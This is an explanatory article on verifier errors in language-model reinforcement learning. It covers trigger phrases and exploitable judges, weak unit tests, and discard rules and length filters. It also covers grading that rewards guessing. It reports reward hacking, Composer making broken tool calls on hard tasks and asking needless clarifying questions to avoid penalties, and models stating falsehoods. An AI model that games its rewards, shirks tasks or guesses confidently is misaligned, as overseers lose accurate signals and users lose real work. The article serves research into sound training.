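| Right answers containing its phrase | 80 | 4 |
| Wrong answers containing its phrase | 80 | 80 |
| Share of the 800 wrong answers accepted | 10% | 10% |
| Share of right answers rejected | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of responses containing its phrase | 50% | 5% |

If training spreads the phrase to every response and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 20% to 50% with verifier A and falls to 5% with verifier B. Both verifiers have the same error rates, and both start with $J=0.9$, which would lead to steady improvement if the errors were random.

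Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the trigger and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give response $i$. It is positive when responses with the trigger are right more often than others to the same question.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, because the model used it while working through a sum. Training with this trigger left the model with 68% accuracy. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. It came from the wording of the prompt. The model learned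 to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its accuracy ended at 2%.

Less common phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually did no harm. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of responses, but the model stopped using it and reached 89%. The simple calculation does not predict this, because a phrase that always earns a reward should never become less common. The phrase may have belonged to a style of response that usually failed, and disappeared as training strengthened more successful styles.

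A trigger does less harm when it is less reliable. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the model learned almost normally. A response that relies on such a trigger earns 0.5 on average, so correct arithmetic earns more once the model gets more than half of its sums right. When the word worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely.

A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can still do more harm. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer with one that accepted them on only one side, which halved the accepted range. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

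The same verifier can also affect two models differently. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect. But accepting near misses made this model's accuracy collapse, while it only stalled the other models. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same broad pattern as the models in the table, so the results are not due to small size alone.

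### Unit tests that accepted wrong programs

Egashira's team chose triggers that would work on any question, whereas the mistakes in Zhang's unit tests arose naturally and each concerned a particular exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP exercises, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one version of the experiment and programs that passed the extra tests in the other. Zhang ran each version five times, with 400 updates per run. Zhang had preregistered the main analysis, recording in advance how to judge the result.

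Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On exercises that neither model had trained on, the model trained with the extra tests was ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, below the threshold of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. But training improved accuracy on new exercises by 1.6 to 2.9 points, with or without the extra tests, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a substantial part of the gain.

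Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed errors in 47.6% of them. Causes of the other failures included defective extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. The 47.6% estimate depends partly on judgement, since it started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang revised the rules for excluding doubtful cases.

Suspect programs, including those not confirmed as wrong, made up roughly the same share of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training (14.5%) as in the last (15.2%). Runs of 800 updates with two other models also showed no growth, although only one of those experiments was large enough to detect a modest increase.

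One reason is that no single habit earned a reward on every exercise. A program that mishandles negative numbers may pass an exercise's tests if they include no negative numbers, but the same mistake gains nothing on an exercise about text. By contrast, adding "Certainly" to a response worked on every sum. In the most common group of confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one that worked.

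Right and wrong programs for the same exercise also often earned the same reward. The update then reinforces the wrong programs, but no more than the right ones. In 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed, however, every rewarded program failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only wrong programs.

Zhang found most of the same wrong outputs in programs written by the models before training, so the tests were rewarding errors the models already made. Checking 16 programs per exercise before training also predicted which exercises would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The result may not carry over to larger models, longer training or longer programs, where a model has more chances to find a shortcut that works across tasks.

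### Judges whose accuracy changes during training

A verifier's false-positive rate depends on the responses it receives. If $w_s$ is the share of a model's wrong responses that are of type $s$, and $a_s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts that type, the overall rate is

$$a=\sum_s w_s a_s.$$

An audit before training measures $a$ for the responses the model writes at that time. Training then makes the types of response that the verifier accepts more common. Suppose a verifier always accepts one type of wrong response and rejects all others. If that type makes up 10% of wrong responses before training, the false-positive rate starts at 10%, but it can approach 100% as the type becomes more common, even if the verifier doesn't change.

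*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why a verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in other uses. If a developer uses a verifier to select existing recordings, its mistakes tend to average out. But training searches for behaviour with a high score, so one rare type of behaviour that the verifier scores wrongly can make the score useless.

An audit can easily miss such a case. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a reliable trigger. A test of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of including none. A training run the size of Egashira's produces 128,000 responses, so about 13 would contain the trigger even if it never became more common, and training could reinforce it each time.

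Huang and colleagues found that a judge that had done well in tests beforehand failed when used in training. They had fine-tuned a small language model to judge maths answers better. Among answers that a rule-based program had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. They then used it to help grade a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during training. After about 450 updates, the rewards the judge gave rose sharply, while those from GPT-4o, a stronger model used as a reference, did not. The Qwen model's accuracy then fell and training collapsed.

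Even at its best point, the Qwen model averaged only 55.6% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% when it trained with the rules alone. It reached 57.3% with the original judge, which had done worse in the advance tests. Simple meaningless responses often fooled that judge too in separate tests, but Huang and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model was too weak to discover such responses during training.

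Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses in other studies. In one, training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs on maths problems, mostly because the model learned to give no answer. In another, 94% of a model's responses became the same stock phrase.

A verifier's accuracy can also change without exploitation, because a better model writes different answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based programs rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without an answer key, caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. That study did not train the models against the judge, so the effect on training is uncertain.

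Ordinary training records contain a reward of 1 for both right answers and wrongly accepted ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that such records are generally not enough to identify the wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee that a developer can reduce them without also losing right answers. The developer needs separate information about which responses were right, much as a lender needs outcomes for applicants it would normally reject.

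### Remedies tested during training

The evidence for remedies comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies tested defences against exploitable false positives during training.

Better verifiers have produced modest gains. Huang and colleagues got their best result with the original judge by applying rules first and sending only rejected answers to the judge. This raised the average score by 2.3 points over rules alone but took 25.7% more training time. Xu and colleagues' small verifier, TinyV, also checks only the answers that rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the average from 51.8 to 54.5 with 6% more time per update. Xu's team did not report how often TinyV accepted wrong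 answers. The benefit also depends on the questions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between rules and a model judge when most answers were numbers, but a large difference when answers were complicated mathematical expressions.

The design of the judge can matter more than its accuracy on old responses. Huang and colleagues also trained with a judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference grader's, and training did not collapse. They suggest that a response can steer written reasoning towards the wrong verdict. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training a judge to reject known exploits prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found ways to make the improved judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

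Repairing tests has had mixed results. The extra tests in Zhang's study removed the inflated reward but barely changed the model's ability. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found a clearer benefit for models that fix software bugs. It trained one model with the original tests and another with strengthened tests, using the same 4,889 tasks. The model with strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 updates, while the other never exceeded 55.5 in 350 updates.

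Part of the difference may come from how *Arctic-SWE* chose tasks. Its training procedure retired tasks that the model appeared to have mastered, and weak tests could cause it to retire a task before the model had solved it. By update 250, the procedure had retired 40.9% of tasks when using the original tests and 29.0% when using the strengthened ones. Zhang used the same 250 exercises throughout, so weak tests could not cause useful exercises to be removed. The tasks in *Arctic-SWE* were also longer, which may have given the model more opportunity to exploit weak tests.

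Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. For one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. If the false-positive figures are shares of all wrong solutions, $J$ fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. The stricter tests may still be worth using, because a model can learn to exploit false positives but can often learn to avoid false negatives. They are a poor choice if they fail correct programs for reasons the model cannot control, such as an unreasonable time limit.

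A third approach uses a trusted grader occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the damaged verifier with a perfect one on some updates. In runs that would otherwise have stalled, doing this on one update in ten restored most of the learning. When the trigger was "python", one in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second update.

The models usually kept the trigger even when their accuracy recovered. They learned to write it alongside correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The damaged verifier then accepted nearly everything and had little further effect, so the models learned mainly from the updates with perfect grading. A developer who stopped using the trusted verifier would be left with the damaged one, which would still accept almost any answer.

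Moya and colleagues propose checking only some responses and using the results to correct the update. Their method makes right answers more likely, and wrong answers that the verifier accepts less likely, if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards those wrong answers. The method had both effects in experiments with simple simulated learners and a language model. The same condition may explain why one trusted update in ten could rescue a model that had stalled but not a model that was learning to invent the output of its code.

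## Training runs that discard failed attempts

During training, a developer can discard some of the model's responses before updating the model, perhaps because they are garbled or reached a length limit before giving an answer. If most of the discarded responses are failures, the model gets no correction for them and can write more responses like them.

### Broken tool calls in Composer

Cursor makes a code editor with its own coding model, Composer. The model does much of its work through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. In March 2026 the company described how it trains Composer on real users' reactions, much as OpenAI used approval ratings for ChatGPT in 2025.

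*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its work with users, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model and tests it before release.

At first, Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

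The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky changes by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the changes it made to a user's code, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward function did not penalize asking too many, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues do not describe the change.

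This is a company's account of its own product, and its figures are for the method as a whole. In a test comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, real-time training made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response times by 10.3%. The account gives no figure for how common broken calls became or how much the fix reduced them, and it shows the fall in editing only in a chart.

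Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating when real users supply the feedback, because those users are trying to get something done. The broken calls complicate this argument because users had good reason to be dissatisfied with them, but Cursor's discard rule kept that reaction out of training.

### How a discard rule rewards giving up

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the benefit of making broken calls. A calculation with two actions shows that ordinary policy-gradient training can produce this behaviour without any planning by the model.

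Suppose the model attempts a task with probability $q$ and otherwise emits a broken call. An attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $+1$, or fails and earns $-1$, so its average reward is $2p-1$. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of making an attempt. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-q$ for an attempt and $-q$ for a broken call.

If the developer drops broken calls and uses no baseline, only attempts contribute to the update. The expected push towards attempting the task is

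$$q\,(1-q)\,(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. If the developer scores each broken call $-1$ instead, these calls contribute $(1-q)\times(-1)\times(-q)=q(1-q)$, and the total becomes

$$q(1-q)(2p-1)+q(1-q)=2p\,q(1-q),$$

which is never negative. For a model that attempts the task 90% of the time and succeeds in 20% of its attempts, the push is $0.09\times(-0.6)=-0.054$ with the discard rule and $2\times 0.2\times 0.09=+0.036$ without it. Under the rule, each failure makes an attempt less likely, and the lost probability goes to the broken call because the model has no other option.

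The model reads the task before it responds, so it can learn to treat tasks differently. Suppose it receives 500 easy tasks, which it solves in 80% of attempts, and 500 hard ones, which it solves in 20%. It initially attempts 90% of each kind. The push is $+0.054$ on the easy tasks and $-0.054$ on the hard ones. If training continues until the model attempts 99% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, the developer's records change as follows.

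| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts kept for training | 900 | 545 |
| Broken calls discarded | 100 | 455 |
| Tasks solved | 450 | 406 |
| Success rate among kept attempts | 50% | 74% |

A developer who looks only at the kept attempts would see a large improvement, even though the model solves fewer tasks. The habit of not attempting tasks is also slow to reverse. If the model attempts a task only 1% of the time and later becomes able to solve it in 80% of attempts, the push towards attempting it more often is only about 0.006, because the model makes so few attempts that could earn a reward. The hot stove effect has the same cause.

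The result depends on the baseline. If the developer removes broken calls before calculating the group's average, GRPO compares the remaining attempts only with one another. Their advantages sum to zero, so the expected push towards or away from attempting disappears. If the developer counts the broken calls as $-1$ in the average but leaves them out of the update, a weak push towards attempting remains. The table ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assumes a large group.

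| Treatment of broken calls ($q=0.9$, $p=0.2$) | Expected push towards attempting |
|---|---|
| Dropped, no baseline | −0.054 |
| Dropped before calculating the task's average | 0 |
| Counted in the average, then dropped from the update | +0.0036 |
| Scored −1 and kept | +0.036 |

Jackson and colleagues do not describe their baseline. A user's request normally produces one response, so a system that learns from live use has no group of attempts to compare. If its baseline is an average over all tasks, the discard rule still pushes the model away from any task on which it does worse than average.

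With Cursor's fix, the push is still zero when $p=0$, because a hopeless attempt and a broken call receive the same penalty. The fix also does not work for clarifying questions. If a question scores 0 and an edit scores $2p-1$ on average, the model has the same reason to avoid hard edits as it had to avoid hard tasks. But scoring every question $-1$ would also discourage the useful ones.

### Attempts that reach the length limit

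Developers usually limit the length of responses during training because long responses take more compute. When a response reaches the limit, the software cuts it off before it gives a final answer, and the verifier marks it as a failure. A 2025 training recipe called DAPO introduced overlong filtering, which leaves such responses out of the update so that training does not penalize sound reasoning because it was cut off.

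In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tried this filter on a 14-billion-parameter model that uses Python to solve maths problems. The filter didn't help, and it increased the share of responses that reached the limit. The researchers suspect that many of these responses were repetitive, and that the model kept producing them because nothing penalised it. They went back to scoring cut-off responses as failures. With that rule, the share above the limit of about 8,000 tokens rose past 10% several times early in training, but the model soon brought it down again.

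In *Part I*, a study of common training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. The filter brought substantial gains at 8,000 tokens but much smaller ones at 20,000. The responses it removed at 20,000 were mostly repetitive or showed no sign of ending. At 8,000, more of them were long arguments that had not yet reached a conclusion.

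The filter's value depends on how many of the cut-off responses would have been right if allowed to continue. Suppose 100 responses reach a low limit and 40 of them would have been right. Marking all 100 as failures produces 40 false negatives. Dropping them all avoids those mistakes but also discards 60 correct grades. If only five would have been right, dropping all 100 avoids five mistakes but discards 95 correct grades, along with the penalty that would have discouraged those 95 responses.

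The effect of a length limit depends on how long a model's responses need to be. Shang's model wrote about 1,000 tokens per response at first and settled at about 4,000, so a response that reached 8,000 was at least twice as long as the average. It is therefore more plausible that most of the cut-off responses were not progressing toward an answer, even though Liu's team found a benefit at the same limit.

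The two studies also seem to disagree about repetition, but they measured different things. Liu and colleagues report that the filter reduced the share of cut-off responses that repeated themselves, whereas Shang and colleagues measured the share of all responses that were cut off. Both could be right. If the number of cut-off responses doubles from 100 to 200 while the number that repeat rises from 60 to 80, Liu's measure falls from 60% to 40% even though more responses repeat. Liu's team did find that the filter led to longer responses at the 20,000-token limit.

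Another possible source of disagreement is whether the software filters responses before or after it calculates the group's average. In a group of eight with two right answers, two wrong ones and four cut-off responses, removing the four first gives the right answers an advantage of $+1$ and the wrong ones $-1$, so the finished responses' advantages sum to zero. If the software instead counts the four as failures in the average and then sets their advantages to zero, the right answers get $+1.73$ and the wrong ones $-0.58$. The finished responses' advantages then have a positive sum, which somewhat encourages the model to finish even though the update never directly penalises the cut-off responses.

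Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, apply the second method more selectively. They zero the advantage of only a random share of the responses that reached the limit, had not given a wrong answer, and did not end in a repeated passage. They test for repetition by checking whether the last 128 tokens are the same as the 128 before them.

They tested this on small Qwen3 models that write programs. When they filtered out every cut-off response, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. Training with the selective filter was steadier than with full filtering or none, and ended with higher accuracy. Filtering a larger share made accuracy peak earlier and lower, and made the model's responses less varied. Filtering just 30% of the eligible responses made responses lengthen about as fast as full filtering did.

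The check for repetition is crude and can miss a model that repeats the same reasoning in different words. When Shang's team tried to filter repetitive responses out of the correct ones, their detector made the opposite mistake. It flagged responses in which the model ran similar code with different inputs to check its result, and both accuracy and response length suffered.

A developer could measure how many cut-off responses were close to a right answer by letting a random sample of them continue past the limit, much as Monedo learned about rejected applicants by approving some at random. The developer would still have to decide whether such responses should count as failures. If the finished product has the same limit, an unfinished answer is of no use to the person who asked, even if the reasoning is sound.

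Cursor chose not to filter in its later work. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that filtering did not help in small-scale tests, and cites a study by Du and colleagues in which filtering made responses lengthen too quickly. Composer 2 also reaches the limit less often than most models, because it can summarise its work and continue from the summary.

### Problems on which every attempt fails

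GRPO discards some failures without any filter, because a group in which every response fails leads to no update. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ fails it $G$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^G$, and a group in which every response succeeds teaches nothing either. The chance that a group leads to any update is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 8 that lead to an update | Groups of 64 that lead to an update |
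|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The model has the most to learn from the problems at the bottom of the table, but training on them almost never changes it. If it never solves a problem, it learns nothing from that problem at any group size. It may still learn to solve such a problem if training on easier ones gives it some chance of success.

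Each of these groups still uses its full share of computing time, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They cite measurements in which writing the responses took between 70% and more than 90% of each training step, although it took 49% to 58% in their own tests.

Removing the group average would make these failures count, but it may make training worse. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, studied plain policy-gradient training, in which a right answer earns $+1$, a wrong one earns $-1$ and there is no baseline. In their experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, dropping problems on which every response failed improved the training reward more than any other single change. Dropping problems on which every response succeeded made little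 difference. They conclude that GRPO outperforms the plain method mainly because it discards groups in which every response fails.

If the model never solves a problem, every response earns $-1$, and the expected update is zero because no response is better than another. But each actual update lowers the probability of the few responses the model happened to write. The lost probability spreads over its other possible responses, most of which are also wrong and some of which are gibberish.

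GRPO gives failed attempts zero advantage only when all the rewards in the group are exactly equal. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the reward includes a small bonus for brevity and one attempt earns 0.01 more than the others. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of about $+2.65$, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones. On the hardest problems, the model would then learn to give shorter wrong answers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this kind of exaggeration as its reason for leaving out the division. Without the division, the shorter attempt would get an advantage of less than 0.01.

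Developers often remove very hard problems before training starts. For one large source of problems, Shang's team had another model attempt each problem 16 times, and kept it only if at least two answers matched the answer key. This removes many problems with wrong keys, but it also removes problems that have correct keys and are just difficult. If the other model solves such a problem one time in 20, the problem has only a 19% chance of being kept.

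After the second stage of training, the model solved more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt. The team then removed the problems it had solved in all eight attempts, which cut the set from 42,000 problems to 17,300. Removing these problems does little harm, since the model can already solve them.

### Training on successes alone

The simplest method, rejection sampling (also called RAFT), discards every failed attempt. The model writes several responses to each problem, a verifier picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on those as if they were worked examples.

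Training on successes alone does not cause Composer's problem, because broken calls and failed attempts both disappear from the data and neither has an advantage over the other. Cursor's original rule did harm because it dropped one kind of failure and penalised the other. In the two-action calculation, training on successes alone gives an expected push of $p\,q(1-q)$, or $+0.018$ for the model that attempts 90% of tasks and solves 20% of them.

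Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, express the same idea through the baseline. Dropping every failure is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of $-1$, which turns rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ into 2 and 0. A constant baseline does not change the expected update as long as the model trains on responses it has just written, so training on successes alone then moves the model in the same average direction as training on everything.

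The two methods differ when the model trains on older responses. Let $\mu$ be the version of the model that wrote the responses and $\pi$ the version in training. Training on everything, with no correction for the age of the data, maximises

$$\sum_{\text{right}}\mu(a\mid x)\log\pi(a\mid x)-\sum_{\text{wrong}}\mu(a\mid x)\log\pi(a\mid x).$$

The first sum can never rise above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The second can raise the objective without limit, because the logarithm of a wrong response's probability falls without end as that probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of responses the model has long since stopped writing, which can eventually ruin the model. Fresh data prevent this, because responses the model no longer writes soon disappear from the data. Training on successes alone also prevents it, since only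 the first sum remains.

Le Roux and colleagues keep the failures but multiply the weight of each one by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)},\,1\right).$$

If a wrong response had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it and that probability has since fallen to 1%, the response's weight is 0.1. If the probability has fallen to 0.01%, the weight is 0.001, and the response has almost no effect on training.

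The tests of these methods used Llama 3 8B on school maths problems, with stored answers that the model had written before training. Training on all the answers without the weights worked at first, but eventually most responses had no recognisable answer. Training on successes alone was stable but substantially less accurate than the weighted method. Accuracy was highest when successes made up about 10% to 20% of the total weight, and it dropped markedly above 50%. If half the stored answers are right, a baseline of 0.7 gives each right answer a weight of 0.3 and each wrong one 1.7, so successes make up 15% of the total.

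Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained two models with several methods, tuned each method separately, and averaged accuracy over three maths tests. RAFT++ is a version of rejection sampling that adjusts for slightly outdated responses and limits the size of each update. Reinforce-Rej is the plain method, except that it leaves out problems where the responses were all right or all wrong.

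| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Plain policy gradient | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

In the comparison between RAFT++ and GRPO, including the failures added 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. With the plain method, including them gave worse results than leaving them out. The age of the data probably explains much of the disagreement with Le Roux and colleagues. Xiong's team collected new responses at every iteration, so training with and without failures should have moved the model in nearly the same direction. Le Roux's team made a full pass over stored answers, and training only on the successes among them does little to move the model away from the one that wrote them.

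Xiong and colleagues found that GRPO eventually overtook RAFT++ even with fresh data. RAFT++ learned faster for about 100 iterations, then slowed. Its responses had become much less varied, which left it fewer new approaches to try. Loosening the limit on how far an update can raise a probability preserved more variety in the Llama model and improved its later results. The researchers infer that training on failures helps a model keep exploring.

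Part of the loss of variety may come from training on problems that the model already solves. Suppose it has two correct methods and uses each half the time. Rejection sampling reinforces whichever method appears in the sample, making it more likely to appear in the next one. Neither method has an advantage on average, but chance can make the model favour one of them. GRPO makes no update when every response is correct, so it does not drift in this way.

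Training that includes failures can also narrow a model's responses, and researchers disagree about how often it does. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning improved a model's average attempt but not its best of many attempts, possibly because the model had only become more consistent at what it could already do. Composer 2 improved on both measures, but Cursor did not train a comparison model on successes alone, so it is unclear whether including failures caused the improvement.

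A developer can also choose which responses to discard. Le Roux and colleagues kept only the first right answer among 64 attempts at each problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong answers. After several rounds, accuracy on the school maths problems reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled at random. The method helped less in the early rounds on harder problems, where right answers were scarce.

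Shang's team had their model make 32 attempts at each problem, then kept half of the failures and half of the successes. They chose the failures at random so that no type of failure would be exempt from the penalty. Among the successes, they favoured those with fewer tool errors, because ordinary GRPO had rewarded right answers regardless of how many tool calls failed along the way. Under GRPO, errors had levelled off at 10% to 15% of the tool calls in right answers. With the new procedure they continued to fall, and accuracy on two competition tests was higher throughout the comparison. A simple count of errors would have favoured responses that made no tool calls, so the procedure treated those responses as if half their calls had failed.

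## Grading in which a wrong answer costs no more than silence

Composer learned to give up on hard tasks because it lost points for a failed attempt but not for a broken call. Most tests of language models create the opposite incentive. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading helps explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

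### Why pretraining produces false statements

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, in which statements aren't labeled true or false. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way will make errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof compares writing a valid response with the simpler task of telling valid responses from invalid ones.

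1. Build a test in which half the responses are valid ones from the text and half are wrong ones chosen uniformly at random.
2. Use the language model as a classifier. It calls a response valid if it gives that response a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong responses to any prompt.
3. Compare the classifier's error rate on this test, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), with the share of errors in what the model writes, $\text{err}$.

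The result is

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{V}{E}-\delta,$$

where $V$ is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes responses with a probability above $1/E$ and how often such responses occur in the text. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

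Suppose the model gives a probability below $1/E$ to 20% of the true responses in the text. Used as a classifier, it misclassifies these responses, which make up 10% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must also write low-probability responses 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, so the model writes errors nearly 20% of the time, about twice the classifier's error rate of 10%.

The bound can be nearly tight, as it is for birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the text, a model that has learned only the format gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then $2\times 0.5-1/364$, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

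To estimate how often a model will face such questions, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people mentioned only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people the text never mentioned, so the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. These errors concern the missing people, so the model may still remember the facts it saw once.

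The exact bound subtracts $2/E$, $\delta$ and a term for sampling error, $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With a calibrated model and a share of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% after a million examples and at least 18.9% after a billion. It also assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. The bound gives little information about errors on country capitals, which appear many times and which models seldom get wrong.

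A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so the bound does not apply to it. Later training could therefore remove hallucinations by teaching a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives this as the reason hallucinations are not inevitable.

### When a guess pays

Let $c$ be the chance that a model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering earns $c$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better at any confidence above zero. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points instead, answering earns

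$$c-(1-c)L,$$

which is positive only when $c>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the grader sets $L/(1+L)=t$, which gives $L=t/(1-t)$.

For $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$. The 2025 paper gives 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds. The table gives the average score for answering, and abstaining always scores 0.

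| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | 40% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.50 |

*TruthRL* (2025) points out that the same incentive appears in GRPO when abstentions and wrong answers get the same reward. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions ("I don't know"). If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the abstentions and the wrong answers all have an advantage of −0.38. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the abstentions have an advantage of +0.71 and the wrong answers −0.71, so the update discourages only the wrong answers.

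### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but on its scale an unhelpful "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors would probably get 5 or 6. The sample is small, and the researchers chose influential benchmarks. Less prominent tests sometimes treat "I don't know" as the right answer.

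Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, that the choice of score can change which model looks better. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without an added instruction to make a best guess. The last column gives the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

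| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

When the models can abstain, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so its lower score in the first comparison was due to abstaining.

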